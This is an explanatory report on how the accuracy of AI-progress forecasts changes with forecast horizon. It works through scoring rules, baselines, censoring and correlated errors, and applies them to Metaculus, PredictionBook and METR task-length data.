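# How the accuracy of AI forecasts changes with time to resolution

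## What a forecast horizon is and how forecasts are scored

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. People who forecast artificial intelligence put probabilities on events ranging from next month's model releases to human extinction before 2100, so their horizons run from weeks to most of a century. Nearly all scored AI forecasts had horizons under five years, so anyone judging how far to trust a forecast for 2050 has to start from how accuracy changed over those shorter horizons.

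In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students, in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who took the other side of the bet, gave at least 16%. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores, the first by any AI system according to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), so the two forecasts had a horizon of about three years and five months. Resolution, the official settling of a question, can come later than the news. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on such questions, the price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved yes with Christiano's agreement.

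*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the median predicted year for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: 2043 as of July 2021, then 2029, 2028 and, in July 2024, 2026. The error shrank from eighteen years to one as the horizon shrank from four years to one. Prediction market traders still thought a gold in 2025 was unlikely when the news came.

A question's wording matters as much as its timing. Neither winning system was open-source, so Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was still open in October 2025, with an estimate of August 2026. A forecaster could have correctly predicted when AI would be good enough at mathematics to win gold and still have been wrong on this question by assuming the winning system would be open-source.

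### Who makes the forecasts

Metaculus is a forecasting site where thousands of people, mostly hobbyists, give probabilities on public questions. Its staff settle each question against written criteria. The site publishes a Community Prediction, a median weighted towards recent forecasts. It has also computed a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. PredictionBook is older and less strict, and lets anyone judge how a question turned out. Good Judgment Open is another public site, where strong results can qualify a user as a superforecaster, someone selected for highly accurate past forecasts. *Scoring Rules* notes that Good Judgment Open compares each user with the community's average, which gives people a reason to skip questions where they don't expect to beat it.

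Bettors have their own reason to skip questions that take years to resolve, since their money is tied up until then. One Manifold trader who bet the Olympiad market down from 58% to 40% called the price a steal but complained that the money would be stuck there for years.

In a tournament panel, by contrast, an organiser recruits particular people and pays them for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people chosen for knowledge of the subject) on forecasts made between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, so the longest horizon in that set is about three years.

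The last large source is surveys of AI researchers. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one in which respondents gave, for each milestone, either the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching it or the chance that AI would reach it by fixed dates such as 2026 and 2036. A survey records each respondent's forecasts on a single day, whereas users of a forecasting platform can revise theirs until the question closes.

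### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Christiano's 8% scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85, Yudkowsky's 16% scores 0.71, and the market's late 93% scores 0.005. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored 0.006 and Yudkowsky 0.026. Researchers average scores over many questions because a single result is weak evidence of whether 8% was a sensible forecast in 2022.

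Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. Picking probabilities uniformly at random is worse. If the answer is yes, the score is (1 − p)², which averages 1/3 over all p from 0 to 1, and by symmetry the average is the same for no. The extra 1/12 is the variance of the guesses, and is in effect a penalty for false confidence.

The best expected score depends on how uncertain the event is, so a score of 0.25 doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster knows nothing. If an event has a 30% chance and the forecaster says 30%, the expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and nobody with the same information could expect to do better. For an event with a 5% chance, an equally accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.0475. Metaculus staff used this argument to defend their own record on AI, but it also implies that a very low average may only mean that the questions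 were easy.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum for yes-or-no questions is 0. Christiano gets ln 0.08 = −2.53 and Yudkowsky gets ln 0.16 = −1.83. The gap is ln 2, or one bit, which is the amount of "epistemic credit" that Christiano offered to give up if AI won. If AI lost, he stood to gain an eighth of a bit, roughly the gap between the base-2 logarithms of 0.92 and 0.84.

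The log score penalizes extreme errors far more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the 99.9% forecast's log score is 0.009 higher. If it doesn't, the 99% forecast scores −4.6 and the 99.9% forecast scores −6.9. The Brier scores for those two misses are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998.

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. One example is a rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct outcome, so that higher is better. On the question of whether a fair die will land on six, a person who honestly said 17% would average 0.72 under this rule, while a person who said 5% would average 0.80.

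Many AI questions call for a number or a date. The forecaster then supplies a whole distribution, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to cover it. Take a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems, with results from 0% to 100%. A distribution over next year's best result implies a probability that the result will be at most 10%, at most 11%, and so on for every threshold. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast with its own Brier score, and CRPS is the average of them all. Rescale the range to run from 0 to 1, write F(x) for the forecast probability of a result at or below x, and write o for the outcome. Then

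CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{o ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome lies at or below x and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecaster who bets everything on one value, CRPS is just the distance to the truth: a guess of 60% against a result of 50% scores 0.10.

Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly over the whole range and a second spreads it evenly between 40% and 60%. If the result is 50%, the second forecaster scores better, with 0.017 against the first's 0.083. If the result is 90%, the second scores worse, with 0.367 against 0.243.

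The log score can also be used for numeric forecasts, by taking the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome. The even spread has a density of 1 everywhere on the rescaled range, so it always scores 0, and any positive score is better. The narrow forecaster has a density of 5 inside the band and scores about 1.6 there. If the result is 61%, one percentage point outside the band, the narrow forecaster's density is zero. The score would then be minus infinity, but Metaculus adds a floor of 0.01 to every forecast, which limits it to about −4.6. By CRPS, the narrow forecaster scores 0.077 for the same result, still better than the even spread's 0.095. The two rules rank the forecasters in opposite orders for this result, so a study's choice of rule can matter a good deal when forecasts are narrow.

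Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. A forecaster who gives ten events a 70% chance each is calibrated at 70% if seven of them happen. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that PredictionBook's least active users were badly calibrated, as events they rated 80–90% likely happened only 50–60% of the time. Good calibration alone is easy to achieve, however. If 50 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster who says 90% on half the questions, of which 45 resolve yes, and 10% on the rest, of which 5 do, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score of 0.09.

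### Baselines and skill

Since a raw score mixes the forecaster's ability with the difficulty of the questions, it needs something to stand against. The skill score is

skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. If 40% of a set of questions resolve yes (a base rate of 40%), the baseline of answering 40% every time has a Brier score of 0.24, so a forecaster with a score of 0.18 has a skill of 0.25. On another set with a base rate of 5%, the baseline score is 0.0475, and a forecaster with a score of 0.045 has a skill of about 0.05. The second forecaster's Brier score is a quarter of the first's, even though the second forecaster barely improved on the baseline.

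The base rate is the usual baseline for yes-or-no questions. It is harder to beat than it looks, because analysts often calculate it afterwards from the same questions they are scoring. Rethink Priorities calculated that a guess of 41% on every question would have scored 0.242 for one set of PredictionBook users, but nobody knew the 41% in advance.

For quantities, the simplest baseline is no change, meaning that next year's value equals this year's. In a fast-moving field, a continued trend is a more demanding baseline. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 40% last year and is 50% now. No change gives 50% for next year and the trend gives 60%. A forecaster says 65%, and the result is 75%. For single-value forecasts, CRPS is the distance between the forecast and the result, so the forecaster scores 0.10, against 0.25 for no change and 0.15 for the trend. The forecaster's skill is 0.60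 relative to no change and 0.33 relative to the trend. An analyst who reports only the first figure is mostly giving the forecaster credit for expecting AI to keep improving.

Metaculus uses an easier comparison than any of these, a forecast that gives every outcome equal probability. For yes-or-no questions, its "Baseline score" amounts to the skill formula applied to the log score and multiplied by 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. A positive score means the forecast did better than equal probabilities, which is easy on a question where the status quo nearly always holds.

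### Three ways to relate accuracy to horizon

*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by niplav, describes three ways to test whether earlier forecasts were less accurate. All three agree in its example of two people forecasting the weather, but not in the invented set below, which has two AI questions with two forecasts each.

| Question | Outcome | Days to resolution | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
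| Will the company release its new model this spring? | Yes | 100 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Will the company release its new model this spring? | Yes | 20 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Will parliament ban the technology within two years? | No | 700 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Will parliament ban the technology within two years? | No | 300 | 10% | 0.01 |

The crudest method pools all the forecasts and ignores which question each belongs to. The two forecasts with the shortest horizons have an average score of 0.26 and the two with the longest have an average of 0.025, so forecasts made further ahead look about ten times better.

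A between-question comparison averages the forecasts on each question, then compares the questions. The release question, open for 100 days, averages 0.26, and the ban question, open for 700 days, averages 0.025. In a set this small, these numbers match the pooled ones. In real data they may differ, because pooling gives more weight to questions with many forecasts.

A within-question comparison is between early and late forecasts on the same question. As the resolution date approached, the score improved from 0.36 to 0.16 on the release question and from 0.04 to 0.01 on the ban question. In this comparison, a longer horizon goes with worse forecasts on both questions.

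The ban was easier to forecast than the release and happened to be the longer question, so the difference in difficulty outweighed the effect of time. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It matters for real data too. When niplav ran all three comparisons on data from Metaculus and PredictionBook, only the within-question comparison gave the same answer on both sites. The Olympiad dates, which moved from 2043 to 2026, are also a within-question series. Such a series shows how much people learned as one event approached, but it can't show whether questions about the 2040s are harder than questions about next year.

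### Two measures that go by the same name

Studies also disagree about what "horizon" means. Rethink Priorities measures from the moment of the forecast to the resolution, which is the ordinary sense. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, measures from the moment the question *closed* to new forecasts. (niplav adds to the confusion by calling the ordinary measure "range" and keeping "horizon" for the point at which forecasts become no better than chance.)

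If a question opens in January 2020, closes in January 2021 and resolves in January 2023, a forecast made the day it opens has a horizon of three years, and one made the day it closes has a horizon of two. Prieto gives the whole question a horizon of two years, the time from close to resolution. This fits Prieto's method, which scores only the forecast standing at the close, but it ignores earlier forecasts. Because each question supplies only one forecast, the result is a comparison between questions. A question that stays open until the day it resolves would have a horizon of zero by this measure, even if people had been forecasting it for five years.

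The scores that Metaculus displays don't show how accuracy changes with time to resolution, because they average over a question's whole life. If the forecast on a three-year question stands at 20% for the first year and 70% for the other two, and the answer is yes, the time-averaged Brier score is (0.64 + 0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 3 = 0.27, although the score was 0.64 in the first year and 0.09 after that.

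Early resolution makes the displayed scores even harder to use. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a question about the programming contest for school students, was scheduled to close at the end of 2079. It resolved in February 2025, about ten months before the community's last predicted date. Metaculus' current scoring rule counts the unused years as zeros in the average, and they make up about 96% of the time the question was scheduled to be open. Anyone who wants to measure accuracy at a given horizon has to rescore the dated forecasts, as niplav and Rethink Priorities both did.

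## Why accuracy should fall with time, and why raw scores can hide it

A forecaster usually knows less about an event four years away than about the same event a month away, so forecasts should get worse as the forecast horizon grows. A short derivation shows how a calibrated forecaster's Brier score changes with the horizon and where it stops getting worse.

Start with a single forecast of probability p. If the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens with probability p, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a score of p². The expected score is

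p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = p − p².

Now average over many questions. For a calibrated forecaster the average of p is the base rate, u. The average of p² is u² plus the variance of the forecasts. Subtracting one from the other gives

expected Brier score = u(1 − u) − Var(p).

The first term is the score for giving the base rate every time, which the forecaster can't control. The variance measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose half the questions in a set resolve yes. A month ahead, the forecaster knows enough to say 90% on half of them and 10% on the rest, so the variance is 0.16 and the expected score is 0.09. A year ahead, the same forecaster can only say 70% and 30%, and the score is 0.21. Five years ahead, it's 55% and 45%, and the score is 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 from knowing only the base rate.

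On a fixed set of questions, the variance of a calibrated forecaster's probabilities can't grow with the horizon. An early probability is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later. For example, 50% today may become 90% or 10%. Averages vary less than the values they average, so early forecasts cluster more tightly around the base rate. Because each forecast should equal the average of later ones, researchers can also test forecasts by how they move, before any question resolves. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves more generally that, under any proper score, better information improves the part of the score that corresponds to this variance.

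Real forecasters aren't perfectly calibrated, which adds a term. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short proof of the standard formula, which Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is u(1 − u) again. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the variance of those observed frequencies, which equals Var(p) when the forecaster is calibrated. "Discrimination" is a less confusing word for it, since it is unrelated to when or how a question resolves.

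The extra term matters a lot at long horizons. Suppose the forecaster whose five-year information supports only 55% and 45% keeps saying 90% and 10%. Discrimination is still 0.0025, but the reliability penalty is (0.90 − 0.55)² = 0.1225, so the score is 0.37. Lost information alone can't raise the expected score above 0.25, the score for always forecasting the base rate. If enough long-range forecasts score much worse than the base rate to rule out bad luck, the forecasters were more confident than their information justified.

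The decomposition needs a fair amount of data. Siegert's proof replaces each forecast with the frequency observed for that forecast value, then compares scores. If 40 forecasts are all different percentages, each "frequency" is a single outcome, 0 or 1, and the forecasts get a perfect score for discrimination. Analysts avoid this by grouping similar probabilities, but with a few dozen AI questions the groups are tiny and the estimates are rough.

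### When the harder-looking questions score better

The derivation holds the questions fixed. In practice, people ask different questions about next month than about 2030, so u can change with the horizon. Here are two invented sets of questions.

| | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 10% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Brier score for always giving the base rate | 0.25 | 0.09 |
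| Skill score | 0.36 | 0.11 |

The long questions have half the Brier score of the short ones but less than a third of the skill. A calibrated forecaster would get the short set's 0.16 by saying 80% on half the questions and 20% on the others, which takes real knowledge. The same forecaster would get the long set's 0.08 by saying 5% on four-fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, and most of that good score comes from the events being rare.

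For a calibrated forecaster, the skill score equals Var(p) ÷ u(1 − u), which is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 for the short set and 0.01 ÷ 0.09 for the long one. It falls towards zero as the forecaster has less information, whatever the base rate, so it is better than the raw score for plotting accuracy against horizon.

A skill score can still mislead when it is calculated across questions with different base rates. Pooling the two sets above in equal numbers gives an average Brier score of 0.12 and an overall base rate of 30%. Always answering 30% would score 0.21, so the pooled skill is 0.43, higher than the skill in either set. The forecasts are no better, but the baseline is worse because it uses one base rate for both sets. A forecaster who knew only the base rate of each set would have a pooled skill of 0.19.

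Meteorologists ran into this problem with forecasts that covered several climates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) simulates 40,000 days of forecasts for two islands where the weather is pure chance, so the best anyone can do is to know each island's long-run temperatures. The forecasts were scored on whether the temperature would be above zero. When the islands had the same climate, the forecasts had no skill, as they should. As one island became warmer and the other colder, the measured skill rose, although the forecasts contained no information about any particular day. If temperatures are above zero on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, forecasting each island's own frequency gives a skill of about 0.46 against a baseline that uses the combined frequency for both.

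They propose scoring each group against its own base rate and, if a single number is needed, averaging the skill scores, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. For the two question sets, the weighted average is 0.24.

Hamill and Juras connect the problem to the 1951 paper behind the name "Simpson's paradox". The paradox can remain even after questions are split by horizon. Suppose 80% of short questions and only 20% of long ones are about model releases, and the rest are easier questions about bans. The overall score can then improve with horizon even though forecasts on both subjects get worse. An analyst would have to split the questions by subject as well, and each split leaves fewer questions per group. This is a real concern for the platforms, since niplav found slightly better scores on PredictionBook's longer questions.

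The base rate can also be too weak a baseline within one group. Siegert looked at forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, made one to three months ahead. The forecasts had a CRPS of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the historical distribution, which gave them a skill of about 0.36. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple model that started from the previous year's temperature scored 0.179. The forecasts' skill against that model was only 0.23.

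### How errors in growth rates compound

Many long-range AI forecasts are trends carried forward. If the forecaster has the wrong growth rate, the error grows every month. Suppose a capability doubles every 4 months and the forecaster assumed 7. After t months the true level has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4) and the forecast by 2^(t/7), so the forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/4 − t/7) = 2^(3t/28).

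That is about 2.4 after one year and about 35 after four.

Those doubling times are close to real estimates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete half the time, in hours of a human expert's time. METR calls this a "time horizon", but this report uses "task length" to avoid confusion with a forecast horizon. METR (2026) estimated that the task length of the best models doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, which it rounds to 7 months. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

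The four-year factor is very sensitive to these inputs. It drops from 35 to 13 if we use 196 and 131 days instead of the rounded 7 and 4 months. METR's interval for the post-2023 doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, and two forecasters who used opposite ends of it would disagree by a factor of about 2.2 after one year and 24 after four. A four-year extrapolation that happens to land close to the truth is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

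Forecast errors grow faster with time when the forecaster assumes the wrong growth rate than when progress varies randomly around a known average. If good and bad years are independent of each other, they partly cancel, so the typical error after four years, measured in doublings, is twice the one-year error. A wrong rate adds the same error every year, so after four years the error is four times the one-year error.

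Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how quickly this can happen. In mid-January 2026, the best measured model had a task length of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but Cotra had raised the figure because growth might have sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. By early March, Cotra guessed that task length would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from five hours in mid-January, task length would reach about 17 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 196 days, and about 77 if it doubled every 89 days, so most of the disagreement was over which past period to extrapolate.

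Forecasters can't settle that by always using the most recent stretch. The research organisation Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both areas, and answers there are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

Even the size of an error depends on the scale used to measure it. After four years, the forecaster who assumed a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4 was wrong by a factor of 35, or about five doublings. In dates, this person expected in seven years what arrived in four. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's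 results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The factor of 35 is therefore correct for task length but doesn't translate directly into how surprised anyone should be.

### When the measure runs out

The same mistake about growth has a very different effect on a benchmark capped at 100%. Suppose AI systems start at 20%, and the ratio of tasks passed to tasks failed doubles every 4 months, while the forecaster again assumes 7 months. The table compares this with the uncapped case.

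| Years ahead | Uncapped measure: truth ÷ forecast | Benchmark: result | Benchmark: forecast | Benchmark: error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 67% | 45% | 22 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 94% | 73% | 21 |
| 3 | 14 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 4 | 35 | 100% | 97% | 3 |

Once scores reach the cap, they stop rising and the forecast catches up. Measured in percentage points, the four-year forecast looks about seven times as accurate as the one-year forecast, although both come from the same wrong belief. Comparing the forecasts with a baseline reveals the problem, since simply guessing 100% would have beaten the four-year forecast. Asking when scores will pass 90% also reveals it, because the forecaster expected this to take 36 months and it takes about 21.

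Saturation affects uncapped measures too, because the tests are finite. Task length has no maximum, but METR has few tasks that take a human more than a day. The test set used to estimate Opus 4.6's time horizon had 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The outcome may then be too uncertain to show whether a forecast of 24 hours was more accurate than one of 100. Forecasts made further ahead are more likely to have this problem,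 because AI has more time to exceed what the test can measure.

### Questions that haven't resolved yet

Unlike the questions discussed so far, a question like "When will AI do X?" has no outcome until AI does X. An analyst who scores only the resolved questions therefore selects those where AI did X soonest. This problem is called censoring, and it can make good forecasters look badly wrong.

Suppose forecasters answer 100 such questions about unrelated events, giving each an exponential distribution with a median of 10 years, so the chance that an event still hasn't happened after t years is 2^(−t/10). Suppose also that they are exactly right. After three years, the chance that a given event has happened is 1 − 2^(−0.3), or 18.8%, so about 19 questions will have resolved. All of them will have resolved before their medians, and about half within 17 months. If the 19 were a random sample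 of the 100, each would have had an even chance of resolving before its median, and the chance of all 19 doing so would be about one in 500,000. An analyst who scored only these 19 could easily conclude that the forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

The resolved questions would suggest that the forecasters expected events too late even if they had expected them too early. If the true median were 20 years, about 10 questions would have resolved within three years, and if it were 5 years, about 34 would have. In both cases, every resolved question would have resolved before the ten-year forecast median, because the dataset covers only three years.

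The remedy is to pick a fixed date and score every question, resolved or not, on whether the event had happened by then. Each forecast implied an 18.8% chance that the event would happen within three years. If 19 of the 100 events have happened by then, the forecasters were calibrated. If 34 have happened, they expected the events too late, and if only 10 have, they expected them too early. This method also gives each forecast an ordinary Brier score, with an expected value of 0.188 × 0.812 = 0.15 if the forecasts are right.

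This requires the whole forecast distribution for each question, including the ones still open. Someone also has to check that each open question is open because the event hasn't happened, not because nobody has resolved it. This approach also tests only the early part of each distribution. A forecaster with a median of 10 years and another with a median of 30 might both have given the event a 19% chance of happening in the first three years, and a three-year record can't distinguish between them.

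Questions with deadlines have a similar problem. "Will AI do X by 2035?" can resolve yes at any time but usually can't resolve no until 2035. Nearly all such questions that have resolved by 2026 will therefore have resolved yes, and scoring only those favors the forecasters who were most confident in yes. For example, the programming Olympiad question was scheduled to stay open until 2079, and it is in today's record only because AI won gold so early.

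### Many questions, few independent tests

The events in the censoring example were unrelated, but the outcomes of AI questions are usually linked. One unexpectedly good model or one chip shortage can move dozens of them the same way. Researchers often treat each question as a separate test of the forecasters, which makes the evidence about the forecasters' accuracy look stronger than it is.

Suppose n forecasting errors have the same variance, s², and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is

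(s² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

With independent errors it would be s² ÷ n. Matching the two gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 40 ÷ 8.8, or about 4.5. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 5 here.

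Suppose forecasters gave 50% to each of 40 events and 28 happened. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the yes rate is about 8 percentage points, so the observed 70% is two and a half standard errors above the forecast and looks like good evidence of bias. With a correlation of 0.2 between questions, the standard error is about 23 points, and the same result would not be surprising. Hamill and Juras make a similar point about weather forecasts, whose errors are correlated between neighbouring places, so the usual statistical tests, which assume independence, may not apply.

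The correlation between errors probably rises with the forecast horizon, because shared mistakes about growth compound while many other errors don't. In a hypothetical set of numeric forecasts on 40 measures of AI capability, each forecast has an independent error with a standard deviation of one doubling at any horizon, and all of them share an error in the growth rate with a standard deviation of half a doubling per year. At one year, the shared error contributes 0.25 of a total variance of 1.25, so the correlation is 0.2 and the effective sample size is about 4.5. At four years, it contributes 4 of a total variance of 5, so the correlation is 0.8 and the effective sample size is about 1.2.

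Only data from new periods can fix this, and it accumulates slowly. Metaculus opened in 2015, so even its complete record covers just two five-year periods that don't overlap.

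## Prediction platforms: all questions and AI questions

Most questions on Metaculus and PredictionBook are not about AI. According to niplav, they range from global catastrophes to the extinction of banana brands. The full set of questions is far larger than the set about AI, so it is better for detecting a general effect of time to resolution on accuracy.

niplav collected about 48,000 probabilities from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, all on yes-or-no questions that had resolved. The PredictionBook figures are forecasts by individual users. The Metaculus ones are points along the Community Prediction, at most 101 per question, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. The longest forecast horizon was just over ten years on PredictionBook and just under four on Metaculus. But half the forecasts on each site had horizons under about four months, and fewer than a quarter had horizons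 over a year.

Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. A positive correlation means that forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. In a fuller Metaculus dataset of 228,872 forecasts that niplav obtained later, the correlation was 0.083. A straight line fitted to those forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.157 at a horizon of zero and rises by 0.025 for each extra year. Chance can't plausibly explain the correlation in a dataset this large, but horizon accounts for less than 1% of the variation in scores.

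Comparing different questions showed an even weaker relationship. The correlation between a question's length and its forecast error was −0.01 across 557 Metaculus questions and 0.02 across 916 in the fuller data, and either could easily be chance. Across PredictionBook's 13,356 questions it was −0.05, which is too strong to be chance in a sample that size and means that longer questions got slightly better forecasts.

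Only the within-question comparison gave the expected result on both sites. niplav fitted a line to each question's scores and averaged the slopes, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. The Brier score rose by about 0.003 for each extra day before resolution on Metaculus, and by 0.0025 on PredictionBook. The direction is credible, but the slopes can't be taken literally, since they imply scores above 1, the worst possible, at horizons of a year or so. A question whose forecasts swing sharply within a few days produces a very steep line that can't be extrapolated to a year. On PredictionBook, the average slope was 1.37 per day until niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts.

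### Why nobody can say when forecasts become worthless

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts stop being better than chance. The method was to fit a curve that rises towards 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and to find where it reaches 0.24. One curve was exponential and started from a perfect score of 0 at the moment of resolution. The other was logistic and could start no higher than 0.125.

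| Forecasts | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first dataset | 75 days | 3.7 years |
| Metaculus, fuller dataset | 111 days | 1.7 years |
| PredictionBook | 1.5 hours | 18 years |

Other versions of the analysis gave even stranger estimates. Comparing whole questions gave estimates between two hours and nine days. Fitting the logistic curve to each Metaculus question separately and averaging the results gave 5 × 10²⁰ years.

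Part of the problem is that the fitted curves had to start at 0. Forecasts made just before resolution already score about 0.16 on average on both sites, and scores barely change as time to resolution increases. A curve that starts at 0 can match such data only by rising almost immediately, which is why the fit made PredictionBook's forecasts look "worthless" after 1.5 hours. When niplav removed the limit on the logistic curve's starting point, the curve started at about 0.16 on PredictionBook and stayed flat.

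The date at which a nearly flat line reaches 0.24 is an extrapolation that depends on the shape chosen for the line. On the fuller Metaculus data, the two curves fit about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.050 and 0.053, but one takes nearly six times as long as the other to reach 0.24. The straight line through the same data reaches 0.24 after 3.3 years.

The score at which forecasts are treated as worthless is also too high. According to Metaculus, 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve no. Forecasting 30% on every such question would give an average Brier score of 0.21, so forecasts would become worthless well before their average reached 0.24.

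The separate fits to individual questions also have a technical fault. The median estimate was 4.18 days with the logistic curve on both sites, and 4.64 days with the exponential one, but these are just the values implied by the fitting software's starting parameters. For a typical question, the starting curve is already flat at 0.25 over nearly the whole range of the data, so small adjustments to the parameters don't change the fit and the software stops. The means are also unreliable, because a few almost flat curves produce extremely large values.

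### Better scores at longer range

Rethink Priorities grouped 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts by time to resolution and found that those made furthest ahead had the best scores. It also calculated the score each group would have had with perfectly calibrated probabilities.

| Time to resolution | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if calibrated | What a forecast of 60% was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
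| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 55% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 44% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 45% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 41% |

The gap between the actual and expected scores is almost the same in every row, between 0.022 and 0.024. The improvement from 0.162 to 0.140 therefore comes from forecasts being closer to 0% or 100%, mostly to 0%. In the samples behind Rethink Priorities' calibration plots, 27% of forecasts made less than a year before resolution were below 10%, compared with 44% of those made more than five years before.

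The last column comes from correction formulas that Rethink Priorities fitted to half the forecasts of users who had made at least 25 forecasts. Forecasters overestimated the chance of yes in every time range, and by more when the outcome was over a year away. The formulas are rough, and Rethink Priorities advises treating them with caution. The one for horizons over five years turns even a forecast of 100% into 75%.

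Forecasts can become more biased and still score better if the events are rare enough. If an event has a 5% chance and the forecaster says 15%, the expected Brier score is only 0.0575. PredictionBook's long-range questions seem to have been mostly about unlikely events. Users asked whether something specific and plausible-sounding would happen within several years, and it usually didn't. Rethink Priorities suggests that people neglect base rates on such questions and are reluctant to give very low probabilities when there is a lot of time left.

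A difference in question mix can thus explain both results. The idea that better forecasters chose the longer questions has little support, because Rethink Priorities found no large difference in how experienced the users were at each range. niplav also found that late forecasts beat early ones on the same question, and the reverse should be true if people knew more about the distant future than the near future.

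Metaculus showed what looked like a more normal pattern in Rethink Priorities' data. On 798 questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.151 in the last year before resolution and 0.169 at the longest range. It was underconfident overall, but here too, events happened less often than predicted at longer horizons. The questions were still a mixture, so the difference of 0.018 doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

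### Metaculus on AI

In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) noted that the Community Prediction's average Brier score on AI questions was 0.237 according to Metaculus' track record page, close to the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Grilo recalculated the score using evenly spaced dates and got 0.230. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions had resolved yes, and someone who knew that and predicted 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, so by this measure the community had essentially no skill on AI questions.

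Metaculus replied with an analysis of every question it had classified as AI. The analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts and 88 questions about numbers or dates with 13,683 forecasts.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No-knowledge baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

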